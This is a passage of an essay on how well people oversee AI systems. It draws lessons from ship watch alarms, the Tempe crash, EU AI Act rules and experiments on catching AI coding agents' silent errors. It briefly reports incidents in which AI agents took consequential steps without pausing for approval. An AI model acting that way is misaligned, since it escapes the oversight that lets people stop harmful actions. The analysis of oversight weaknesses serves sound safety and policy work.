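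The exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a database. Blue Note Logic's *Human oversight* quotes the rule, under which nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which could exempt many of the most likely users.

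Two checks are much better than one only if the checkers make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly accepts 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept 4%. But if half of each checker's mistakes come from faces so alike that anyone would be fooled, both will accept about 11%. The word "separately" helps because it should stop one checker from simply agreeing with the other, but the same misleading image can still fool both.

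None of these oversight duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 or August 2027, as the European Commission noted when it proposed to postpone them. The regulation postponing them entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the first of those dates, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). According to the law firm VdA, the rules will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

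A high-risk system already on the market before the EU AI Act's rules start to apply to it is exempt unless someone substantially modifies it later, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)). Shipping regulators were stricter and required existing ships to fit watch alarms too.

### How well does one person catch an AI system's errors?

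The best recent experiment is by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*. They had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained an error that made an automatic check fail. In the last two, it contained a silent error, which passed the check but broke a stated requirement. In one of these, the code ignored refunds it was supposed to subtract from a customer's bill. The researchers had told everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

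Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with usable results, or 39%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the failed tasks. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond the required check, but many reran the example supplied or asked the agent to check its own work, neither of which was likely to reveal the problem. Their tests produced evidence of the error in only 35 cases, and in five of those they did not recognise it.

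Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though those groups had only six and seven people. Success rates varied even more by task, from 8% to 75%, so the average of 39% is a poor guide to other kinds of work.

Four of the six tasks in this experiment contained an error, whereas an officer may keep watch for months without meeting a serious danger. People would probably do worse if errors were rare, and one result gives some support for this. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive.

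*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) gives lower figures from a working laboratory. It describes three X-ray experiments in which one person worked with a lead AI agent and several subordinate agents. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the subordinate agents' errors. The person did not necessarily overlook the rest, because the agents found many errors themselves, perhaps before anyone else could. The percentages also exclude any errors that were never found. The person was most useful for judging whether the results made scientific sense, often from graphs.

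Neither study measures how well a person catches an error that appears once in several weeks of good work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports that research in this field consists mostly of artificial checking tasks and conceptual arguments. For rare failures, the evidence from ships, Tempe and laboratory studies of vigilance remains more direct, although none of it concerns modern AI agents.

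### Where the comparison breaks down

People who oversee AI from an office can sleep at home, work short shifts and hand over to a colleague. These conditions remove much of what caused Danio's grounding, but they would not prevent the problem in Tempe, where a rested operator streamed television from the start of the drive.

Speed makes an AI system harder to oversee. A watch alarm waits at least three minutes after a reset, and a car at 45 mph travels more than two miles in that time. Software can act even faster. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies incidents involving AI agents, includes cases in which users could see that something was wrong but had no time to stop it. In other cases, the agent took a consequential step without pausing for approval.

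A ship keeps moving while its officer sleeps, but many AI systems can safely wait for a person. An agent that needs permission to delete a database, for example, can do nothing until somebody answers. This advantage doesn't extend to AI that controls a car or a power grid. But if an agent requests approval 300 times a shift and one request in 3,000 is harmful, the overseer will see one harmful request every ten shifts on average, and could easily start to approve requests by habit, as an officer presses the reset button.

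*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing finished work misses too many errors and that people must supervise agents while they run. The first claim fits the programming experiment. But the Tempe operator and many ships' officers failed to watch their machines continuously, so moving people from reviewing to watching may only exchange one weakness for another.

AI errors can also be harder to detect than a ship's approach to rocks. Charts show where the rocks are, so an officer or a simple alarm can check the ship's position against them. A person overseeing an AI system often has no such reference for its answers, and has to work out what could be wrong before testing for it.

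AI errors are also currently more frequent than groundings. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which took at most ten steps before a person intervened, so in most of them the automation did not yet handle almost everything. Frequent errors give people a reason to keep checking, but that reason weakens as the systems improve.

Weaker oversight of a better system can still be an improvement. If a share *e* of outputs are wrong and the overseer catches a share *d* of those, the share of outputs that are wrong and get through is

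*e* × (1 − *d*).

As an invented example, if a system is wrong 10% of the time and its overseer catches 60% of the errors, 40 errors per 1,000 outputs get through. If the system's error rate falls to 1% but the overseer becomes complacent and catches only 20%, eight get through. The argument from precedent is therefore strongest where a single missed error can be disastrous, because a lower average is then little reassurance. It also applies when a company still assumes the overseer catches 60% of errors long after the true figure has fallen.

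### Which measures carry over?

The reset timer transfers least well, because it detects activity rather than attention. In the programming experiment, people who fixed a silent error spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. An alarm reset by keystrokes would have gone off more often for the people who fixed the error.

Eye tracking is better suited to driving, where the danger is on the road ahead. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. Eye tracking looks much less promising for checking code. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded where people looked and found no reliable difference between those who caught the errors and those who missed them.

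A more useful feature of the watch alarm is that it passes an unanswered warning to somebody else. A company could similarly alert a second overseer or pause the system. Keeping the alarm switched on has been a problem on ships. The consultant David McFarlane has suggested making it start automatically when a ship leaves port, but he expects any such rule to take four to ten years (IMarEST, 2025). A company that runs AI agents could block them from starting until an overseer has logged in, without waiting for an international agreement.

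Adding a second person, as ships do, can also work for overseeing automated systems if that person has a separate task and does it independently. The lookout on Commodore Goodwill was on the bridge but busy with the same arrival checks as the officer. Two people who both read an AI system's summary of its own work could fail in the same way. Limits on working hours are easy to apply to people who oversee automated systems. After the crash, Uber limited its operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift and required a break after two hours.

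The most useful maritime lesson may be to keep ships further from danger. A route one mile further out would have saved Danio even with its officer asleep. The equivalent for an AI system is to restrict what it can reach and make its actions reversible, so that an error does little harm before somebody notices. These measures don't depend on anyone's attention, but they limit what the system can do, just as a longer route uses more time and fuel.

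Companies can also test the people who oversee an AI system by slipping known errors into its output and counting how many they catch. Shipping companies can't plant hazards in front of a ship at sea in the same way. If an overseer catches 30 out of 50 errors, their true catch rate is probably between about 46% and 74%. Testing might improve performance too. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 28% of silent errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, though practice may explain part of the gain. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, and a company can't plant kinds of error it hasn't thought of.
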